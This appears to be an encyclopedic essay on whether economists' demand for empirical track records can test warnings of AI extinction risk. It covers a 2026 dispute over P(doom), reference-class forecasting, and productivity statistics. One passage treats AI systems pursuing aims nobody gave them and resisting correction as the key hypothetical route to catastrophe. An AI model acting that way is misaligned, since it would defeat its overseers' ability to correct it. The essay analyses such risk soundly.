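# Demands for empirical track records when assessing risks from unprecedented AI systems

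## What is being asked for, and why economists ask for it

To demand an empirical track record is to ask someone who warns of a danger to support the warning with past outcomes, such as accidents or earlier forecasts that came true. Economists and people who write about economics often ask this of those who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) poses a catastrophic risk (harm on the scale of many millions of deaths) or an existential risk (human extinction, or a loss equally permanent). Economists also routinely ask it of each other. The demand is harder to meet for AI because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so there are no outcomes from them to study.

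### The dispute of September 2026

The question reached a wide public on 8 September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon wrote on X that AI firms were gambling with people's lives and that their own staff sincerely think the technology may wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Two days later, the post had passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

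Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's former colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A senior Pentagon official dismissed the claim as a doom loop.

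The public had testimony and a number, known as P(doom), for the probability that AI causes human extinction. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that no data support that number. (Shendruk also gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is Coxon's date.) The economics columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" and said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to make such an estimate.

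The Clark Center, which polls panels of economists, also publishes a weekly column on markets. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), dated 25 September, the columnist Duncan Weldon discusses extinction in little more than a paragraph, then turns to risks that matter whether or not one takes that scenario seriously. These are overvalued shares, and investment so concentrated that a fall could hurt the whole economy. Weldon can compare overvaluation with past episodes, which he cannot do for extinction. Railways in the nineteenth century and the internet at the end of the twentieth both led investors to overpay for a technology that did transform the economy. Goldman Sachs, whose forecast he quotes, expects AI investment to rise from 1.8 per cent of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8 per cent in 2028, compared with peaks of 2 to 5 per cent in earlier build-outs. Because the column is about markets,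 it would be unfair to conclude from its focus that Weldon dismisses the danger of extinction.

Not all economists reacted this way. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a post of 19 September on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced an anguished passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson argues that taking AI seriously no longer requires faith in anyone's extrapolations, only attention to the news, since AI has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem and dozens of other open questions in mathematics. Tabarrok added no comment, so the post shows his interest but perhaps not his agreement. Aaronson thinks events have met the demand for observation, which he does not reject. They have met it for capability, but solved mathematics problems are not harms, and how far they bear on danger is a separate question.

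The economics writer Noah Smith goes further than Tabarrok. In December, in *AI biosecurity*, Smith and Naam (2026) discussed the use of AI to design deadly pathogens, which Smith calls the most pressing issue facing the species. He argues from a mechanism, which is that the human body has vulnerabilities much as computer code does. Natural viruses exploit them by accident, but people with AI could exploit them on purpose, and the current wave of cyberattacks suggests to Smith that many people would be willing to do so.

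### The terms, with a car insurer's files

A track record is a body of past outcomes from which people judge the reliability of a system, a theory or a forecaster. Suppose a car insurer's track record covers 10,000 drivers over one year, 560 of whom crashed (the figures are invented). The base rate is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind, here 5.6 per cent. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone has chosen as comparable to the one at hand, and the choice can make a large difference to the estimate. For example, the insurer could reach a different estimate for a 19-year-old in a sports car by comparing the driver with other teenagers instead of all drivers.

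Suppose also that 1,000 of these drivers were reckless, each with a 20 per cent chance of crashing in a year, and that the other 9,000 were careful, each with a 4 per cent chance. That gives 200 crashes plus 360, the 560 in the file. A new customer arrives from the same population. Before learning anything about her, the insurer gives a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that she is reckless. This is the prior, the probability of a claim before some piece of evidence comes in. Then she crashes. A crash is five times as probable for a reckless driver as for a careful one (20 divided by 4), and that factor of five is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is true. The rule for combining the two is

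posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds of recklessness were 1 to 9, so the new odds are 5 to 9. The posterior, the probability after the evidence, is therefore 5/14, or about 36 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 200 of the 560 crashes involved reckless drivers.

A novel risk is a possible harm that has never occurred, from a system or situation without close precedent. If a customer wants to insure a flying car of a design that nobody has flown, the insurer can use records for other vehicles (such as helicopters or early motorcars), reason from the engineering, or decline to quote. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a posterior probability for a novel risk. His post gave neither a prior nor any likelihood ratios, and much of the September argument was about whether the figure was based on anything of the sort.

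### Five different demands

Requests for evidence about AI risk come in at least five kinds, and evidence that satisfies one kind may not satisfy another.

The plainest demand is to show the harm by pointing to people whom AI has hurt and counting them. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, contrasts the harms that AI already causes with extinction scenarios, which he regards as fantasies that have made matters worse. Harford has a gentler version, in which people might learn something about large losses from smaller ones they can observe. He cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives, or a billion pounds, to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Those systems put the chance of AI causing the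 largest disaster at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

One demand is for evidence in the **productivity figures**, usually total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. The reasoning is that a technology strong enough to overpower humanity ought first to be strong enough to move GDP. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, describes a public bet on growth with a pot of $425,000, with mostly economists on the side of slow growth and mostly AI researchers on the other. The AI researchers' side forecasts growth of 15 per cent, nearly three times the 5.3 per cent that Smith gives as AI experts' most optimistic forecast in a survey. Smith treats the bet as quite separate from whether AI will kill anyone, and a person could well win it and still be wrong about the danger.

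**Show a precedent.** Weldon can show one for overvaluation. For extinction, the nearest thing to a precedent is a list of earlier prophecies, which the political scientist Mueller (2026) compiled in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller's reference class is in effect confident predictions of doom, and the predictions in his examples failed.

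One request is for a **tested model**, which sets out the causes of an outcome and how they combine, and has already made correct predictions. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks for something close to this, using a formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V. The hazard H is the probability of the damaging event, the exposure E is the value of what the event could damage, and the vulnerability V is how badly the event would damage it. Benthall puts the exposure at no more than every human life from some date onward, but he objects that "AI" is too loose a word for anyone to assign a probability to the hazard. Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-author at Marginal Revolution, has also asked for a formal model of the danger.

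Another demand is that people who warn about AI show **a good forecasting record or a market position**. Unlike the other demands, this one tests the person giving the warning rather than the warning itself. Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford remarks that this is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), an August post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen suggests that worriers spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. He says many of the bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm in which the options would pay out before anyone died. Few worriers buy them, which suggests to him that, deep down, they do not expect things to go so badly. Yglesias replies in *The economy could survive a downtick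 in A.I* (2026) that people who expect AI to transform the economy have good reason to buy shares, whatever else they fear from it.

### Where the preference comes from

By the early 1980s many economists distrusted their own field's statistics. Edward Leamer complained in "Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics" (1983) that analysts could get very different answers from the same data by changing the variables in the equation. In his example, whether the death penalty seemed to deter murder depended on the analyst's choices. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in "The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics" (2010) that much of the field had since recovered, mostly because of research design. A research design here is a plan for finding two groups that differ only because of a lottery, a legal cut-off or some accident of policy, so that a later difference between them can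 be attributed to a cause rather than coincidence.

David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage is probably the best-known case. The textbook model of a competitive labour market implies that a higher minimum wage reduces employment. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants across the two states before and after the rise. They subtracted the change in employment in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey, using Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. They found no loss of jobs. Other economists contested the data for years, but the dispute was about restaurants and payrolls, and the elegance of the textbook model could no longer settle it.

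Economists have other reasons to be wary of a good story. Harford recalls Roger Babson, one of the first economic forecasters, who believed early in the twentieth century that Isaac Newton's ideas could predict the economy. The method did not work especially well, but Babson prospered by advertising the forecasts that had come true. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress in October 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their own shareholders. That presumption had supported years of light regulation, and within a year of his testimony US unemployment stood at 10 per cent. Cowen has recently extended the doubt to economic reasoning in general. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he laments in a March 2026 monograph that the intuitions economists have relied on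 since the nineteenth century no longer seem to work.

His request for put options comes from a different idea, the old principle of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices are a better guide to what they believe and want than their statements are.

### The case for the demand, and the worry about it

At its best, the demand holds all warnings to the same standard. A clever person can argue persuasively, step by step, that almost any catastrophe is coming, and a listener who cannot check the steps can still check outcomes. The people who warn may also have a financial interest. Anthropic was planning to list its shares when the September dispute broke out, and both Weldon and Benthall remarked on the timing, although Constantin notes that Coxon had left two months before his own equity would have vested. With a public record of outcomes, nobody has to judge who is sincere.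 False alarms also do harm, because a needless slowdown in AI would delay whatever medicines and growth the technology was going to bring, and most of the people who lost out would never know. Economists who have seen confident theories in their own field fail and hurt other people have some right to ask for a track record from people in other fields.

The worry is that economists developed these methods for events that have already happened, usually many times. Card and Krueger could not have done their study if New Jersey had not raised its minimum wage. Angrist and Pischke accept that any single finding is local to its time and place, and their answer is to gather more findings from other times and places. That is sensible advice for minimum wages but of little use for a machine that nobody has built. If the danger is real, the first complete observation of it might also be the last, and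 some critics conclude that the standard would exclude every warning about something new. Even a good record can leave out what matters. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their figures may have been accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether that power would sit in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford, who has little patience with P(doom), concludes that they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

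## Historical base rates and the choice of comparison

People who ask for a precedent want to treat AI as one case among many, and forecasters have an established method for doing so. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he stumbled on it in the 1970s, while leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment for Israel's Ministry of Education. About a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how much longer they would need to finish a draft. The answers centred on two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 per cent had never finished and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. Fox, whose own guess had been close to everyone else's, rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried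 on and finished eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the two-year guess an inside view, because the team had based it on the details of its own project. An outside view starts from the outcomes of similar cases and sets most of those details aside. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique, neglect past statistics, and so forecast too optimistically.

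### How to forecast from a reference class

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the procedure in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how outcomes in that class varied, and places the new project within that range. The procedure is meant to correct large forecasting errors. Rail projects cost on average 44.7 per cent more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. These forecasts had not improved in seventy years.

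Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004. Its class for roads held 172 completed projects, and 80 per cent of them had overrun by 32 per cent or less. A planner who will accept only a one-in-five risk of going over budget therefore adds 32 per cent, budgeting £132 million for a motorway estimated at £100 million. A planner who accepts even odds adds 15 per cent. Flyvbjerg recommends even odds mainly for investors with many projects, who can cover an overrun on one with savings on another. A project that stands alone needs a bigger margin. A base rate therefore does not determine how cautious to be, and no savings elsewhere could offset human extinction.

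The outside view works partly because past outcomes already include the effects of problems nobody foresaw. Kahneman's team could not have predicted the divorces and illnesses that delayed its book, but similar upsets must have delayed the teams that Fox remembered. Experts often do badly without this check. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, cites an experiment in which chief financial officers of large American companies estimated a range for the next year's return on shares, and were 80 per cent sure the return would fall within it. The actual return fell outside the range 67 per cent of the time.

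Flyvbjerg found that promoters of big projects understate costs and risks, sometimes from honest optimism and sometimes to win approval. If AI companies resemble the promoters of railways, their staff's estimates of the danger are more likely to be too low than too high. People who doubt warnings about AI often assume that the outside view supports them, but on this point Flyvbjerg's findings count against them. Critics who regard talk of extinction as advertising would pick a different reference class, perhaps companies that exaggerate the power of what they sell.

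Flyvbjerg criticises managers who call their projects unique. These managers perform significantly worse than others. California, for example, has never built a high-speed railway, but dozens of other places have. Even the people running NASA's Apollo programme, which put the first humans on the Moon, insisted that the basic knowledge and technology already existed. McKinsey Quarterly claims that forecasters can find a class of comparable cases even for ground-breaking inventions. It gives the example of the music company EMI, which invested heavily in the CT scanner in the 1970s with little experience of selling medical equipment. Although the scanner was new, forecasters could have compared EMI with other companies entering unfamiliar trades. Flyvbjerg concedes that a truly unique project has no outside view, and that a class of past cases may fail to predict an outcome more extreme than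 any of them. Extinction would be such an outcome.

### What economists forecast for AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how AI would change the US economy. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The team invited 4,866 experts. The economists who finished were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers by experience and region.

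Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and cuts research that used to take years to months or even days.

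A capability counted only if AI could supply it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14.0 per cent. The median estimate for rapid progress was 10 per cent, so a minority with higher estimates pulled up the average.

The economists also forecast economic outcomes, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050, with the researchers' historical parallels.

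| Measure (US) | Recent figure | 2050, all things considered | 2050, if progress is rapid | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | The boom after the Second World War |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | Before most women took paid work |
| TFP growth a year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | About 2% after the Second World War |
| Wealth held by richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 1939 |

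These changes are substantial, but most of the numbers would be familiar from twentieth-century America. The parallel is weaker for labour force participation, the share of adults working or seeking work. The official monthly series starts in 1948 and has never gone as low as 55 per cent. Participation was also low in the 1950s because many women were not looking for paid work, not because machines had displaced them. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

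The economists were very uncertain about their median forecasts for the rapid scenario. Their 80 per cent interval for 2050 ran from 1.0 to 7.0 per cent for growth and from 45.5 to 61 per cent for participation. The AI experts expected higher growth in that scenario, 5.3 per cent, but no group came near the 30 per cent that some writers on AI have discussed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises respondents' written reasons. Many economists used earlier technologies as a reference class. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and said AI would probably take a long time too. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.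 Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past, since the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions.

Some economists named existential risk, along with war and social collapse, as an extreme outcome that could drag down growth. The published 80 per cent intervals leave out the worst tenth of outcomes, so an economist who gave AI a 9 per cent chance of destroying the economy could still put the lower bound at 1 per cent growth. A median of 3.5 per cent therefore doesn't show that the economists considered the technology safe.

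### Whether economists disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They took the variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, and split it into four parts:

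78.7% + 16.1% + 4.9% + 0.3% = 100%.

Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounts for 78.7 per cent of the variation in the growth forecasts. Differences between economists about growth in the same scenario account for 16.1 per cent. Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will arrive accounts for 4.9 per cent, and disagreement between economists about that accounts for 0.3 per cent. Disagreement about effects is therefore roughly fifty times as large as disagreement about capabilities. The gap is wider for participation in 2050, at 39.7 per cent compared with 0.2 per cent.

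A follow-up survey was consistent with this result. In February 2026 the researchers gave a shorter version of the survey to a separate panel. The median economist on that panel assigned the rapid scenario a 20 per cent probability, twice the figure in the main survey, but growth forecasts hardly differed between the two surveys.

The finding depends on how mild the economists expect the effects to be. If rapid progress adds only a percentage point to growth, economists can disagree about its likelihood without disagreeing much about growth. Karger and colleagues show the reverse with an invented example. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects 8 per cent growth if it happens, while another gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects 6 per cent growth. Disagreement about capabilities then accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about effects for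 about 3 per cent. The researchers also accept that two people who chose the same scenario may have pictured different AI systems, although the written reasons suggest that this mattered little.

So an economist can expect very capable AI and still forecast an ordinary economy, because the forecast depends mainly on how they think economies absorb technology. They base that view on the technologies they chose for comparison.

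### One technology in three classes

The car insurer faced the same choice with the 19-year-old in the sports car. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many of them treat it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the main rival theories have the same problem, and that the versions that avoid it give very little guidance about what to expect. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. There is a probability of a crash given that the driver is a teenager, and another given that the driver owns a sports car, but there is no further fact about which is *the* probability of a crash. That clears up what probabilities are, but Hájek accepts that people still have to decide which one to act on.

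An insurer with thousands of customers can manage the reference class problem. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether advanced AI will wipe out humanity is an individual case, and here are three ways to choose a reference class for it.

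Economists usually place AI among general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which spread through a whole economy. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of these in 2005, starting with the domestication of plants. None of them caused human extinction, so the base rate of extinction in this group is 0 in 24.

AI also belongs among technologies that frightened people. Ten examples are railways, smallpox vaccination, mains electricity, test-tube babies, gene splicing, genetically modified crops, particle colliders, leaded petrol, the CFC gases that damaged the ozone layer, and nuclear weapons. Again, none caused human extinction, but leaded petrol, CFCs and nuclear weapons did grave harm, so the rate of large-scale harm is 3 in 10. The list is only an illustration, and swapping a few entries could easily double or halve that rate.

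Those who fear AI most tend to compare it with encounters in which a more capable species or society met a less capable one. Around 70 per cent of North America's genera of large mammals died out near the end of the last ice age, not long after people had spread across the continent, though researchers still dispute how much hunting and climate each contributed. Neanderthals and all other human species except ours are also extinct. Encounters between human societies seldom ended in extinction, but the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by perhaps 90 per cent in the 150 years after 1492, mostly from disease.

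The answers run from zero to about 70 per cent. A forecaster could try to blend them by giving each class a weight. The technology classes contribute nothing, so the chance of extinction is 0.7 times the weight on rival species. Raising that weight from 5 to 20 per cent raises the chance from 3.5 to 14 per cent. Evan Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent, leaving aside his ten-year deadline, would need a weight of one in seven. A forecaster can't get the right weight by counting past cases, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider probabilities of this kind too unreliable to guide policy.

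The choice of reference class rests on a belief about causes. Steam engines had no aims and did nothing unless people ran them, so grouping AI with them means assuming that it will remain a tool. Grouping it with rival species means assuming that it will pursue its own aims competently. People who make either assumption have largely decided how risky AI is before they count any past cases.

### A forecaster in 1750

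Even the obvious reference class can mislead. A forecaster in England in 1750, if given modern historians' figures, could have used past growth to predict how rich people there would be in 2020. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015), by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, estimates that output per person had grown by about 0.2 per cent a year over the preceding centuries. If that rate had continued for another 270 years, people would have become about 1.7 times as rich (1.002 to the power of 270), but they actually became more than ten times as rich.

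A wider interval would hardly have helped the forecast. No country had sustained growth of even 1 per cent a year per person for two centuries, and a careful forecaster would have said so, much as economists now say that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The forecast would also have seemed accurate for decades, because British growth per person stayed well below 1 per cent a year until the nineteenth century. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that rising population would prevent any lasting gain in living standards. His argument fitted almost all of recorded history, but it soon stopped fitting Britain.

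An inside view could not have done better in 1750. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for almost forty years, and England had plenty of cheap coal, but nobody could have worked out a tenfold rise in incomes from these facts, and anyone who claimed to have done so would have deserved to be doubted.

Forecasters today have the advantage of a record that includes the Industrial Revolution. If they study changes in the pace of growth as well as year-to-year growth, they have at least two cases, farming and industry. Two cases in some ten thousand years are enough to show that such changes happen, but far too few to predict when another might come. The Industrial Revolution is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of ordinary growth, but it made people richer, so it is hardly a reason to expect disaster.

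### When to leave the class

Sceptics can fairly reply that people announce breaks with history far more often than such breaks occur. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 such claims come true. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of five would raise the probability of a claim from 2 per cent to only about 9 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take a likelihood ratio of 49. The real rate is hard to establish, because people forget most of the failed claims and hardly anyone announced the Industrial Revolution in advance. It is probably low, though, so a claim that this time is different should start with the odds against it.

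Flyvbjerg lets managers use a smaller margin than their reference class implies only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. Evidence that they are worse calls for a larger margin. The promoter of Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 added 25 per cent to the base cost for contingencies and optimism. Consultants at Arup found no advanced risk analysis that would justify so small a margin, so they applied the standard 57 per cent for rail, which raised the estimate from about £320 million to £400 million. Edinburgh's tram no doubt differed from other trams in many ways, but to justify a smaller margin, the promoter had to show a difference that would affect the cost.

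Electricity was slow to raise productivity largely because owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors. If AI systems did most of the reorganising needed to adopt them, the main reason to expect a long delay would disappear. Karger and colleagues report that the median economist expected generative AI to assist 10.1 per cent of working hours in 2030, up from 3.35 per cent in 2024, and put the top of the 80 per cent interval for growth in the late 2020s at 4.0 per cent. Adoption and growth far above those figures would suggest that electricity had become a poor guide to AI's effects.

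For extinction risk, the important difference from steam engines is whether AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them and resist correction. Clear, repeated cases of this would justify giving more weight to the comparison with rival species, and a long run of highly capable systems without such cases would justify giving it less. A forecaster can shift this weight gradually. Kahneman advises starting from the base rate and then adjusting it. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the city's average for women and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

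## Measured productivity as evidence about danger

Economists who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did can check productivity statistics for signs that they are wrong. They look mainly at total factor productivity and labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Some people go further and argue that a technology that has barely changed these figures cannot be powerful enough to endanger humanity.

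### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate of how much AI should add to productivity is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu first circulated in 2024. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a growth-accounting result. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of economic activity times the average saving on them. For example, halving the cost of tasks that make up 2 per cent of the economy raises productivity by about 1 per cent.

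Acemoglu began with 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Weighted by wages, 19.9 per cent of tasks qualified. Automating many of them would cost more than it saved, so he applied the finding of a computer vision study that 23 per cent of the work the technology could do was worth automating. He therefore estimated that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks over the next ten years.

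For the saving on each task, he averaged two experiments. Professionals who used ChatGPT wrote business documents about 40 per cent faster, and customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 per cent more enquiries an hour. The average is 27 per cent. Labour accounts for only a little over half of the cost of the work, so total costs fall by 14.4 per cent:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. He then cut the estimated ten-year gain to 0.53 per cent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

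*AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, splits the formula into four inputs: the tasks AI can do, the share of those tasks worth automating, labour's share of costs, and the gain per task. Newer evidence has changed estimates of these inputs by different amounts.

The range of tasks within AI's reach has grown most clearly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework to a wider set of occupations and put that range at about 40 per cent of the economy, twice his figure. His estimate of the share worth automating is probably too low as well, because it came from firms that would have had to build a vision system for each purpose, while an office worker can now subscribe to a general model. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that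 generative AI was already used in 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025. Acemoglu had expected AI to automate 4.6 per cent of tasks in a decade, although using AI during an hour's work is a much weaker condition than profitably automating that work.

Labour's share of costs has fallen only slowly. The saving per task is still the least certain input. Penn Wharton started from a saving of about 25 per cent, close to Acemoglu's average. But in "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, linked the answers to official pay records, and found average time savings of 3 per cent and no detectable effect on earnings or hours.

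These choices change the estimates a great deal. Among those that Karger and colleagues collected, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's range is 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year, between seven and nearly twenty times Acemoglu's estimate. Even an extra 1.3 points would raise American TFP growth only slightly above its pace after the Second World War.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important part, faster research and development. Better inputs to his formula cannot fix this omission. Even if AI could do every task, every task was worth automating, and the labour cost fell to nothing, the formula would return only labour's share of costs, a gain of a little over 50 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year for a decade. It could never have predicted explosive growth, because Hulten's theorem is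 an approximation for small changes and this version has no term for machines that speed up invention. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that Acemoglu deliberately looked no further than ten years ahead. People who cite his 0.66 per cent against warnings about much more capable systems are using it for something he did not estimate.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, asked whether computing and AI would soon push economic growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating. He set that threshold at 20 per cent a year.

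Nordhaus's theory depends on how easily machines can replace people. If capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using more than 1 per cent more of it per worker, a growing share of all spending goes to capital. Eventually the supply of workers hardly limits output, and the economy can grow as fast as machines can make more machines. Such a shift should show up in the national accounts long before growth reaches 20 per cent, so Nordhaus tested for six signs of it. Two tests were positive, three negative and one ambiguous. The two positive trends were so slow that simple extrapolation put the threshold a century or more away.

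Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this exercise every month. The lab kept three of the six tests and added measures such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve indicators.

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | Neutral |
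| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could point either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Positive | Three indicators, one strong and two mild |
| Fast productivity growth is escaping the official figures | Negative | Dropped until better data exist |

One of Nordhaus's negative results is now weaker evidence than it once was. The Stanford researchers think a fully automated economy would get more and more output from each unit of capital, so the ratio of capital to output, which he expected to rise, might well fall.

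In July, two of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's twelve indicators gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". An indicator counts as mild evidence if it reaches the top fifth of the range expected from its history before 2020, and as strong evidence if it reaches the top twentieth. If the economy had not changed, two or three of the twelve should have reached at least the mild threshold by chance, and six did. But the indicators tend to move together, and the lab measures each one against its 2010 level, so a trend that began long before modern AI can count as strong evidence simply by continuing, as happened with both of the strong results. In an earlier version of the page, the economist Phil Trammell remarked that the lab's data held little sign of rapid automation. Interest rates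 have since moved from neutral to mild.

People who expect a sudden change reply that Nordhaus extrapolated from a period before the relevant machines existed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites his conclusion alongside a broad range of growth models that predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. The two are compatible because the models describe what follows once machines can replace people, and Nordhaus tested whether that was happening yet. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted the tests as real evidence and said that outside-view economics alone would suggest a less than one in two chance of a singularity by 2100, but still put a meaningful probability on one happening soon.

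### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, the rate was 0.3 per cent. Overall growth had been 2.1 per cent in the previous quarter, and forecasters had expected 2.8 per cent in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, so the change over a full year is a better guide. Productivity rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

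In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson put US productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7 per cent, against 1.4 per cent a year over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "J-curve". Companies that adopt a new technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which the statistics record as costs without matching output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. He thinks the United States has now reached the "harvest" phase. Yet in July, the tracker run by the Stanford lab he directs showed no break from recent levels in labour productivity growth.

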